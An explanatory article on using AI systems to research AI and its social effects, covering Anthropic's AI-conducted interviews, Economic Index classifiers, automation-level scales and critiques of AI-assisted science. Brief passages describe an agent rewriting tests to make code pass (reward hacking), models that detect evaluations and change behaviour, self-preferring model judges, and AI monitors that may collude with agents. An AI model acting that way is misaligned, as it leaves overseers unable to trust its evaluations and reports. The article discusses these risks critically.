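# AI systems as contributors to research on AI and its effects on society

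## What it means for AI systems to study AI

Companies and academics now use AI systems to study AI. The systems interview people about AI, sort records of how people use it, run experiments on other AI systems and grade the results. Much of the public evidence about this practice comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and publishes reports on its own models.

For example, over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed about AI by Claude. According to the company's study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude asked each person a set list of questions and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. To learn what people feared, it asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude-based classifiers then sorted the fears in each transcript into categories.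 A user who found Claude too eager to agree with people would therefore have complained about this to Claude, and Claude would have decided whether the complaint belonged under "sycophancy", the field's word for that eagerness.

Claude is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are also language models. Using a model is attractive because hiring human interviewers for a week of conversations in 70 languages would have cost a great deal. How much readers can trust the answers depends on which parts of the work the model did and who checked it.

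### The steps of an inquiry

An empirical study has roughly six steps: choosing a question, collecting data, labeling the data, running an experiment if the question calls for one, interpreting the results, and judging whether they hold up. AI systems now take part in all six, though people still do far more of the work in some steps than in others.

People still make most of the choices about research direction. In the interview study, according to Anthropic, researchers defined the questions and goals, Claude drafted an interview guide, and the researchers revised it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is a report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It uses the term direction-setting for deciding which questions to study and which experiments to run, and concludes from public documents that people at the leading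 AI companies still set the higher-level direction. It also describes an Anthropic project in which AI systems designed every experiment and a human only set the direction. The report argues for new disclosure rules and relies heavily on the companies' voluntary statements, so the accuracy of its account of who does what depends on the accuracy of those statements.

Collecting data can mean holding interviews, as Claude did, or gathering logs of past conversations. Labelling means assigning a category to each item, and a percentage in a published chart is often just a count of these labels. Anthropic's categories of fear include cognitive atrophy, loss of autonomy, and dependency. A person who says she can no longer write a letter without AI could fit any or all of these, since the classifier allowed several labels per person, and the model assigned the labels in such cases.

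Researchers run experiments with agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web search. An agent asked to find out whether a training method makes a model lie less might write the code, start the training run, read the error messages, fix the bug and start again. An automated researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and reports studies with little human help. Many of these experiments concern alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims and follow the limits their developers intend. Alignment failures are specific unwanted behaviours of a model, such as lying and sycophancy. Pistillo and colleagues think the leading companies are close to handing the execution of AI research over to AI systems entirely, including most of the code and the scoring signal that steers a model's training.

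People and AI systems both do some of the interpretation. Anthropic's interview tool looks for themes and picks out quotations, and researchers then validate and interpret the findings. Researchers often leave judging to a model judge, a language model that grades, labels or compares outputs. For example, a researcher might show it two answers to the same medical question and ask which is more accurate. People at the AI companies review some of what agents do, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, they mostly see cases that other AI systems have already flagged and filtered.

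Judging research requires a standard, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the paper's results. Researchers who tune a method against one benchmark can end up with something that works only on that benchmark, so careful researchers keep a held-out test that whoever is developing the method does not get to see.

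A benchmark score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know. For instance, Anthropic's economic researchers use Claude's success rate on tasks to estimate which tasks AI might automate. A proxy can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure, especially when a capable system is working to raise the score. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the intended task. Good proxies are difficult to find for hard-to-supervise tasks, because these tasks have no clear success criteria and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. A plausible example is picking the research programme that will look most worthwhile in ten years.

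### How much of a step the AI system does

Naming the step doesn't specify how much of it the AI system did. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposed a scale for this in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is the database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. Epoch's version splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since adopted the scale, writing the levels as AL0 to AL5. The examples below all use the same task, labelling interview answers by the fear they express.

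| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | A researcher reads and labels every answer by hand |
| AL1 | Gives occasional small help with lookups, ideas or wording | The researcher asks a model for a clearer name for one category |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | A model suggests a label for each answer, and the researcher confirms or changes every one |
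| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | A model labels batches of answers with the researcher's categories; the researcher settles unclear cases and merges the batches |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks what people fear; an agent devises the categories, labels everything and hands back a summary for approval |
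| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent decides that the answers need sorting, sorts them and publishes the findings |

In AI development, the top level, AL5, would cover much more than labelling. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a newspaper report on Anthropic's use of the scale, describes an AL5 system as one that, without a human, identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution.

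Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 probably matters most for research, because that is where AI takes over small decisions from the person, such as which categories to use and which odd cases to drop. These decisions can determine a study's result. Averages over many tasks can also mislead. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may stay involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. The scale also measures only who does the work, so a high level is not evidence that the work is good.

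### The roles an AI system can play

Another way to sort the uses of AI in research is by the role the AI system plays. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, distinguished four roles in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024). Their article draws on papers in which scientists from many fields proposed uses for AI. They capitalise the names of the roles as a reminder that these are scientists' visions and are not inevitable.

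The Oracle helps design studies. It searches and summarises a literature too large for anyone to read, and it suggests hypotheses. An AI system that reads the alignment literature and proposes an experiment would be an Oracle. The Surrogate is used in data collection, where it produces substitutes for real data, for example by answering a survey as if it were a human participant. The Quant annotates and analyses datasets that are too large or complex for people, as Anthropic's classifiers do. The Arbiter evaluates finished work by reviewing papers or predicting which findings will replicate. A model judge does the same kind of job on a smaller scale.

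Claude's role as interviewer doesn't fit any of these well. Claude questioned real people and chose what to ask next, whereas a Surrogate would have answered the questions. Messeri and Crockett say their list is not exhaustive, and research on AI seems to call for at least two additions.

An experimenter acts on the thing under study and observes what happens. It might train a small model on altered data, or try to trick another model into breaking a rule. An interviewer does this too, in a milder way. A witness about itself provides its own reports as evidence. Researchers ask a model why it took some action, or whether it noticed that it was being tested, and treat the reply as data. Such reports can be wrong, as people's accounts of themselves can, but psychologists have had much longer to learn where people's accounts go wrong. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models recognise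 that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so good conduct during a test, like a self-report, needs corroboration from other evidence.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett worry more about how trusting AI tools affects scientists than about the mistakes the tools make. They fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less", and they describe three illusions that could keep scientists from noticing it.

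The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may think she knows why it occurs, although an accurate predictor can bear little relation to the process that produced the data. The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one is considering every testable hypothesis, when one is considering only those that AI tools are good at testing. Messeri and Crockett note that when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour because they are easy to run online. AI researchers may similarly drift towards studying whatever a model judge can score if the judge is inexpensive to run. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or can represent all of them, when it carries those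 of its training data and developers.

The last two arise from what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop in a field, which is efficient but leaves the whole field vulnerable to one pest. They argue that better models will not remove the danger, because the error is in how people judge their own understanding, and that more human-like tools could make it worse. They do not oppose using AI in research, and they see little risk when, say, a scientist has AI write code she could have written herself.

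The evidence for the three illusions is uneven. Experiments support the illusion of explanatory depth. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, with no basis for it, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge. The other two illusions are predictions about what would happen if AI-assisted work came to dominate, and they rest mostly on analogy and the history of science. One could object that scientists have always depended on expertise they do not share. Messeri and Crockett grant this, but answer that people welcome AI tools as collaborators free of human weaknesses and trust them more than they would trust a colleague or ordinary software. The title of a *Nature* editorial on their article, *Why scientists trust AI too much – and what to do about it*, treats the diagnosis as correct.

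### How this differs from studying chemistry with AI

A chemist who uses AI to predict a protein's shape runs all of these risks, but she can check the prediction against the protein itself, which is independent of the AI system. When an AI system is used to study AI, the object of study is much less independent of the system.

An AI system used to study AI may share the flaws of the system it studies. In a self-referential evaluation, the system being judged, or a close relative of it, also does the judging or builds the test, as when Claude grades Claude's answers. A model judge may show self-preference, rating its own outputs higher than independent raters do. A subtler concern is correlated errors, mistakes that several sources tend to make together, so that their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Models from one company learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so if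 three of them accept the same bad argument, their agreement may be little more evidence than one model's judgment. Pistillo and colleagues raise the same concern about AI monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they oversee or even collude with them.

Psychology survives even though psychologists are themselves human. They catch one another's errors partly because they differ in training, background and interests. But a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, all with the same blind spot, and those copies are less likely to catch the errors it causes in one another's work.

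AI developers have a stake in research on their own systems. Anthropic, for example, stands to gain from findings that Claude is useful and safe. The company has set up an institute to study how AI systems behave in use and how AI affects jobs, social resilience and AI research itself. The institute's page invites applicants to help "surface what only a frontier lab can see". The claim is reasonable, since outsiders do not have the company's usage logs or internal records, but for the same reason they cannot easily check what the company reports. System cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's capabilities and safety tests, are similarly hard to check. Drug companies also test their own products, but regulators set terms for those trials and can demand the data. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose how they use AI in their own research voluntarily and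 sporadically, and that each company uses its own metrics.

Finally, each model release can change both the AI doing the research and the AI being studied. Suppose Anthropic repeated its interviews next year and more people said they feared for their jobs. People might have become more worried, but they might also have used a different Claude, the interviewer might have probed harder, or the new classifier might define the category more broadly. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by running the old classifier on the new interviews, but only if the company still had the old model available.

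When AI systems are used as tools for AI research, they can also change the models being studied. AI agents now generate and filter some of the data used to train later models, so an agent's mistake may become a trait of the next model that researchers study. Messeri and Crockett described a version of this problem in 2024, suggesting that errors would be especially hard to trace once new models learned from the outputs of earlier ones.

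## AI systems interviewing people about AI

Anthropic could analyse what people typed into Claude, but not what they did with the answers or how they felt about AI. To find out, it built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with instructions for conducting interviews. It first tried this on 1,250 working people and published the results in December 2025. It then opened the interviews to Claude users in general, and 80,508 took part.

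### What people decide and what Claude decides

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) divides the work into planning, interviewing and analysis. People make most of the decisions in planning. For the first test, researchers chose the groups to interview and wrote a goal for each. With scientists, they wanted to learn how AI fits into daily research, how far scientists trust it and what keeps them from using it more. The researchers put these goals, advice on good interviewing and their hypotheses about each group into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Claude therefore had the hypotheses when it drafted its interview plan. This is a risk because an interviewer who knows what the researchers expect to hear may probe harder for it.

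Claude conducts the interviews by text, and each takes about 10 to 15 minutes. Two participants have posted transcripts, titled *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *Anthropic Research Study*. In both, Claude asks what the person last used an AI chatbot for, and then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything. Claude's remarks between these questions vary a little. One participant had been trying to find out why some privacy software had broken a computer's wifi, and Claude replied that this sounded like a specific technical issue before asking the magic wand question.

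Follow-up questions could change the results. According to Anthropic, many people first wished for more productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, their answers often turned to life outside work. An office worker in Colombia, for instance, spoke of having had time to cook with their mother. A survey with a single open question would have recorded some of these people as wanting to do their jobs better. But asking people why they want something also invites a loftier answer, and the transcripts can't show which answer they would have given a week later.

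In the analysis stage, Claude uses the transcripts to answer the research questions. For the larger study, its classifiers sorted people's wishes and fears, allowing only one main wish per person, and rated each person's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7. A small team at Anthropic analysed the results after removing identifying details, and manually checked the quotations it planned to publish.

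### What the interviews found

Anthropic recruited the 1,250 participants through crowdworker platforms, websites that offer small online jobs, and accepted only people whose main occupation was not crowdwork. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative fields, mostly writing and visual art. In the general group, 86% said in an accompanying survey that AI saved them time, but 69% mentioned the stigma of using it at work and 55% were anxious about its effect on their future. All 125 creatives wanted to keep control of their work, though many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. Of the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI, while doubts about trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of their interviews. Anthropic released the transcripts with the participants' consent, so other researchers can recode them and see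 whether they get similar percentages.

One result conflicted with Anthropic's usage data. In the interviews, 65% of people described AI's main role as working with them on a task and 35% as doing the task for them. In Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic suggests that the two samples may differ, that people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, or that they may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. The percentages also measure different things, because the interview figures are shares of people and the usage figures are shares of tasks. Someone who collaborates with AI on one long report and has it write twenty short emails could truthfully describe AI's main role either way.

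For the larger study, Anthropic used a pop-up to invite people whose personal Claude accounts were at least two weeks old. It did not offer the interviews through its business products. The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work, according to Anthropic. Another 14% wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, and a similar share wanted help managing their lives. Overall, 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted.

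The most common fear was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by its effect on jobs and the economy (22%) and a loss of human autonomy (22%). Some 11% worried about sycophancy and 7% about existential risk, which includes human extinction. Around 11% voiced no concern. The same person often had related hopes and fears. For example, people who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it.

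### How far to trust the percentages

These percentages depend on Claude having read the transcripts correctly, and Anthropic's main article on the study gives no figure for how often its classifiers agreed with human readers. Pew Research Center published such a figure when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to code open-ended survey answers. People coded 1,200 answers, and Pew's researchers compared the model's codes with the human codes and rewrote the model's instructions to fix systematic mistakes, repeating this until they were satisfied. The model eventually agreed with the human codes 89% of the time. Because Pew tuned the instructions on the same answers it used for scoring, agreement on new answers may be somewhat lower. In an earlier study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic also compared Claude's labels with those of three people.

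The results depend on the definition given to a classifier as well as on its accuracy. Anthropic's article gives two figures for unreliability. The 27% figure comes from answers to the question about how AI could develop in ways people would not want, while the 37% figure counts everyone who discussed the problem in any substance, anywhere in the interview. Both measures are reasonable, but they would give rather different impressions of how often people raise the problem. A classifier with more false negatives than false positives would lower either figure.

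The most awkward replies for Claude to classify are complaints that might be about Claude itself, such as those about sycophancy or excessive restrictions, the latter mentioned by 12% of people. Claude might undercount these complaints because of self-preference, or overcount them because of its training. Anthropic could check by having people, or another company's model, label a sample of transcripts without seeing Claude's labels.

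*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) is a second analysis of the same interviews, and it relies even more on Claude's inferences. Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang had Claude infer people's occupations, career stages and fears for their own jobs, often from passing remarks. They found that for every extra 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that people already use Claude for, the share who felt their job was under threat was 1.3 points higher. Early-career workers were also more worried than senior ones, though Claude could infer a career stage for only about half the participants.

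Massenkoff and Huang warn that the inferences could be wrong and that structured surveys should confirm the findings. Claude might, for example, interpret a programmer's vague worry about AI as fear for their own job, but interpret the same words from a primary school teacher as a worry about society. The correlation would then partly reflect Claude's beliefs about which jobs are at risk. The researchers made this less likely by having Claude base its judgement on direct quotes, but Claude still had to interpret them.

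Even if the answers were coded perfectly, it would be unclear whom they represent. People who had tried Claude and given it up were unlikely to see the invitation, and those who accepted it were willing to spend ten minutes or more talking to Claude about AI. Claude also asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges these problems but argues that question order can't fully explain the link between hopes and matching fears. The strength of that link varied by topic, with factors from 1.6 to 3.0, whereas an effect of question order should be about the same for every topic. This is a fair argument about the differences between topics, but it doesn't show how much question order strengthened the link across all of them.

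Participants also knew that they were talking to an AI system about AI, and some spoke to the interviewer as the Claude they used every day. A person in South Korea who had lost a friend while confiding in Claude told it, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." Someone who feels this close to Claude might be franker with it than with a stranger, or more reluctant to criticise it. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its first test. It also reports that almost 98% of participants in that test rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, but people can enjoy a conversation without being candid, so these ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the answers.

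### Asking people who may not use AI

A conventional survey avoids several of these problems. For the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, including people who did not use AI, and weighted the answers to match the population. People chose from fixed answers, so no model had to interpret what they meant. In the survey, 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

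The two studies' figures on fears are not directly comparable. In the YouGov survey, 64% were worried about job loss, almost three times the share of Claude users who raised jobs or the economy. But YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms and counted anyone at least somewhat worried, whereas the Claude users had to come up with their own fears. People usually select more items from a list than they would name unprompted.

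The survey gives some idea of how unusual the Claude users may be. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and in private were less worried than the public about every harm on the list, and they trusted every institution more, including AI companies. They supported government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else. If the people who accepted Claude's invitation resemble this group, the interviews probably understate how worried the public is. The survey also has weaknesses, since it drew on an online panel and its fixed list of harms would miss any fear not included.

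### Social scientists' objections

Some qualitative researchers think the interviews have shortcomings that better sampling would not fix. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), who study digital technology at Penn State, argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that Anthropic's tool can gather qualitative data but cannot do qualitative inquiry, the work of understanding what people's experiences mean to them. Cotter added in Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* that Anthropic seemed to "misunderstand (or misconstrue)" what qualitative research is.

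Cotter and colleagues say that a human interviewer responds to tone and demeanour as well as words, while Claude works within instructions written beforehand. Human interviewers also have a background that affects what people tell them. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too. Good researchers reflect on how their own position affects the work and tell their readers about it. Cotter and colleagues say that Claude has no life history to draw on and cannot reflect in this way. Like Messeri and Crockett, they add that this does not make it neutral.

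The point about tone applies to any text interview, including one conducted by a human, and Claude can respond to answers that nobody foresaw. The point about reflection is harder to answer, and part of it doesn't depend on Claude's abilities. Cotter and colleagues note that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study. Without these, readers can't judge how the interviewer influenced the answers. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the prompts and hypotheses.

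A reader, Fadi Najadat, agreed with much of the criticism in a comment below the article, but asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews across many countries and languages. People may also speak more openly to a machine. *MimiTalk* (2025), a paper on another AI interviewing system, cites research in which people answered more candidly through anonymous digital interfaces than with human interviewers, especially on sensitive subjects. A sharper reply, Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, answers a letter from scholars who hold that only humans should do qualitative research. It still takes seriously the letter's charge that AI harms the environment and exploits workers.

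Najadat's question is about what is practical, and Cotter and colleagues could reply that 80,000 shallow interviews don't add up to a deep one. Experiments can at least partly test whether AI interviews are shallower.

### Experiments with AI and human interviewers

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer. Both used the same chat window and the same interview guide, which covered how students seek help with their studies. The two human interviewers were trained but not experts. The AI interviewer ran on a small, openly available model that the researchers hosted themselves. On the first day it repeated questions and in one case produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system. That left 41 interviews.

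| Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Average characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

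The AI interviewer collected about 65% more text, mainly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. The differences in answer length and specificity were not statistically significant, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a human advantage of up to 0.7 points on the specificity scale. Only people talking to the AI skipped questions. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, or that the AI's constant probing may have become repetitive.

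They stress that the results do not show AI can replace expert interviewers, and they think human interviewers would have done better face to face, where they can build rapport. But the model was far less capable than those the leading companies now offer. The interviews weren't about AI, so the experiment can't show whether people soften their views of AI when an AI system is asking.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) had already compared AI and human interviewers in a university class, with students as the human interviewers after a ten-minute lesson, although Guven and colleagues describe their own comparison as the first of its kind. The developers of another system, quoted in Digital Scholarship's *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale*, had sociology doctoral students from Harvard and the London School of Economics assess its transcripts. The doctoral students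 rated the interviews roughly comparable to those of an average human expert, but they were judging them against what such an expert might have achieved, without matching human interviews to read.

Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which Ryan Kennedy and his colleagues assigned 2,243 American adults to give their views on immigration and tariffs either to an AI chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions or in an ordinary survey. People who talked to the chatbot wrote more than twice as many words and gave an average of 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. But their opinions had also become slightly more polarised when the researchers asked for them again later.

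The shifts were small, and the experiment had no human interviewers for comparison, so explaining oneself to anyone might have the same effect. Even small shifts matter in interviews about AI, because the interviewer's questions could change the attitudes that researchers want to measure. A student in Japan told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude seemed to be deciding where to draw the line, and added that "even what I just said" didn't feel like their own opinion.

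### Language models in place of respondents

Some researchers also use a language model in place of the respondent, a role Messeri and Crockett call the Surrogate. A researcher might describe a person to the model, say a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who rarely uses AI, and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces something like a poll, which is accurate only to the extent that the answers match those of real people.

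*InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests a more modest use, trying out AI interviewers on simulated participants before they interview real people. The researchers paired each of five AI interviewers with each of three topics, one of which was the use of generative AI in office and other knowledge work. They ran the resulting 15 studies, each with 30 participants, once with simulated participants and again with real people (450 in total), and compared the evaluations of the two sets. They present the comparison as evidence that the simulation can predict how real studies turn out.

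This design is demanding because the same interviewers interview both simulated and real people on the same topics. But a simulation can be good enough for choosing an interviewer and still misrepresent public opinion. For example, simulated office workers could expose an interviewer's leading questions even if they were much more enthusiastic about AI than real office workers are.

Researchers could use the Public Record survey to test directly whether a model can simulate people's attitudes to AI. They could ask it to answer as a representative sample of Americans and see whether about 15% of the simulated people trusted AI companies, as in the survey. The model's training data would have to end before Anthropic published the results, since a later model might repeat them. Researchers would also have to check differences between smaller groups, such as the gap in worry about jobs between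 daily AI users and people who never use it, because a model can get a national average right while getting most individuals wrong.

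## A model classifying how people use it

Surveys and interviews depend on what people remember and will admit about their use of AI. AI companies have a more direct record in the conversations themselves. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people use Claude for, usually based on samples of about a million conversations. Claude reads and labels these conversations, as it did the interviews.

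Researchers had already used a language model to predict AI's effect on jobs. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human raters judge which tasks in American jobs people could do at least twice as fast with a language model. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues summarise the conclusion as a forecast that software built on language models could one day automate around half of all tasks. This is slightly stronger than the original claim, because Eloundou and colleagues also counted tasks where AI would only help the worker.

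GPT-4 was in effect rating the prospects of models like itself. In the first Economic Index paper, Handa and colleagues compared such forecasts with actual use and found that the two largely agreed, particularly on software development and writing. However, language models had produced the labels for both the forecasts and the usage data.

### From a conversation to a job task

Anthropic's researchers study conversations using Clio, a system that runs Claude over the conversations and gives the researchers only grouped results, so they do not normally read the conversations themselves. In the first paper, a task appeared in the results only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts matched it. This rule keeps a single user's unusual request out of the published data, but it hides rare uses. Handa and colleagues left out business customers.

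To label the conversations by task, the researchers used O\*NET's list of nearly 20,000 job tasks. Clio arranged these into a tree, and for each conversation Claude chose a broad branch, then a narrower one, until it reached a single task. If someone pasted in a program that kept crashing, Claude might choose computing, then software maintenance, and finally "modify existing software to correct errors". A wrong choice near the top of the tree would put the conversation in the wrong line of work. People checked Claude's task assignments, and the results were very similar when the researchers let Claude match a conversation to several tasks.

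In this first sample, 37% of conversations fell under computing and mathematical occupations. The label describes the request and not the person, so this isn't the share of users who were programmers. Someone who asks about their own diet, for example, adds to the count for dietitians. The paper's figures on how far AI has spread through each job count a task after as few as 15 conversations. By that measure, about 36% of occupations had some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% had it in at least three quarters.

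Claude also labels how each person worked with it as one of five patterns. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task with little discussion ("translate this document"), and in a feedback loop, the user hands over a task and sends corrections. The other three count as augmentation, in which AI supports the person's own work: learning about a topic, working on a task together (task iteration), and asking Claude to check the user's work (validation). Handa and colleagues classed 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation.

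Feedback loops and task iteration are easy to confuse because both involve several rounds of messages. If someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, that is a feedback loop under Anthropic's definition. If the user had also suggested a few phrases, Claude might have classified the conversation as task iteration, which counts as augmentation rather than automation. The split between automation and augmentation, the Index's best-known result, therefore depends partly on how Claude classifies such conversations.

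### Claude's estimates of time, autonomy and success

Task labels show little about how hard the work was or whether Claude did it well. "Debugging" could mean correcting one typing error or repairing a large program. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (January 2026), Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues therefore had Claude answer more questions about each transcript. They call the answers economic primitives, meaning simple measures that economists can combine. The primitives cover task complexity, the user's and Claude's skills, the purpose of the conversation, Claude's autonomy and its success.

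The researchers took a million conversations from Claude's website and apps in November 2025, and a million records from its API, which companies' software uses to send requests to Claude.

| Claude's estimate | Conversations | API records |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time a person needs with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of tasks Claude completed successfully | 67% | 49% |
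| Share of use that was for work | 46% | 74% |

Claude also estimated that users could have done 88% of the tasks without it, and rated its own autonomy in the conversations at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy here means how much Claude decides, which differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph is highly automated, but it leaves Claude few decisions.

Going by the table, Claude makes people about twelve times faster, but Claude guessed both of the times behind that figure. Claude also rates its own success, so self-preference could make the success rate too high. Because it sees only the conversation, it may count advice as a success even if the user later found that it was wrong. For the API, it sees only one request and one reply, often from the middle of a longer exchange. Appel and colleagues suggest that the API's lower success rate may reflect the lack of chances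 to clarify and correct, but success may also be harder to recognise from so little text.

Economists could easily rely too heavily on these figures. Appel and colleagues used the success rates to recalculate how much of each occupation Claude can do, which changed the ranking of jobs. They also calculated what would remain of each job without the tasks Claude already performs. Travel agents lost complex planning and kept ticket sales, while property managers lost bookkeeping and kept contract negotiations. If Claude overestimates its success more on planning than on bookkeeping, economists who rely on its success rates will misjudge which jobs are at risk.

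Appel and colleagues compared the new classifiers with human judgement. For conversations, a researcher rated a small set of transcripts that Anthropic had permission to read because the users had sent it feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. They revised or dropped classifiers that did badly, and found that a simple question about success matched human ratings better than an elaborate one. They describe the nine they kept as "directionally accurate", and warn against taking any as exact. The main report gives no agreement rates. People who send feedback have also probably had unusually good or bad conversations.

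They also point to outside data. In earlier work, Claude's estimates of how long software tasks take correlated with the time people actually spent. Its estimates of the education needed to understand users' messages were higher for occupations in which more workers have degrees. These checks support comparisons between tasks, but they can't validate the averages. If Claude's estimates of human time were all twice as high as they should be, the correlation would be just as strong, but the true average would be about an hour and a half instead of 3.1 hours. The education check also isn't fully independent, because Claude assigned the occupations from the same messages. A message full of legal terms would tend to get both a high education estimate and a legal occupation.

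### What the 2026 editions found

Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that use of Claude had become more varied. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

The same edition found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after the researchers also controlled for factors such as country and choice of model. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but acknowledges that keen early adopters may simply differ from later ones, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

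Another possible explanation is that Claude, which judged whether the conversations succeeded, was better at recognising experienced users' successes. These users discuss their work with Claude more, so their conversations may contain clearer signs of success. Suppose both groups really succeed 70% of the time, and Claude wrongly counts a fifth of each group's failures as successes. If it recognises 90% of the new users' successes and 95% of the experienced users', the measured rates will be 69% and 72.5%. That would create a gap about as large as the one Anthropic found, even if users had not improved with experience.

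Anthropic last updated the Index in June 2026. By then, many people were using Claude through Claude Code, an agent for programming, and Cowork, an agent for other computer work. Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations continuously instead of a week at a time, and had Claude label the main thing each conversation produced. In chat and Cowork, explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%.

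The continuous samples help check the topic labels. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Requests for recipes peaked at around 6 p.m., and personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A classifier that assigned topics poorly would not have produced such sensible patterns. The labels for autonomy and success can't be checked this way because they have no expected pattern over time to compare them with.

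Claude rated its autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. For instance, producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of messages in chat or Cowork, but only one human message in Claude Code.

Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to records of their use. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do more of their work a year later, and over a third expected it to do most or nearly all of it. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within the year. People who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and four other aspects of work. This correlation is more reliable than one in which Claude measures both variables, because people stated their own expectations and Claude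 only classified their use. But the respondents were not typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

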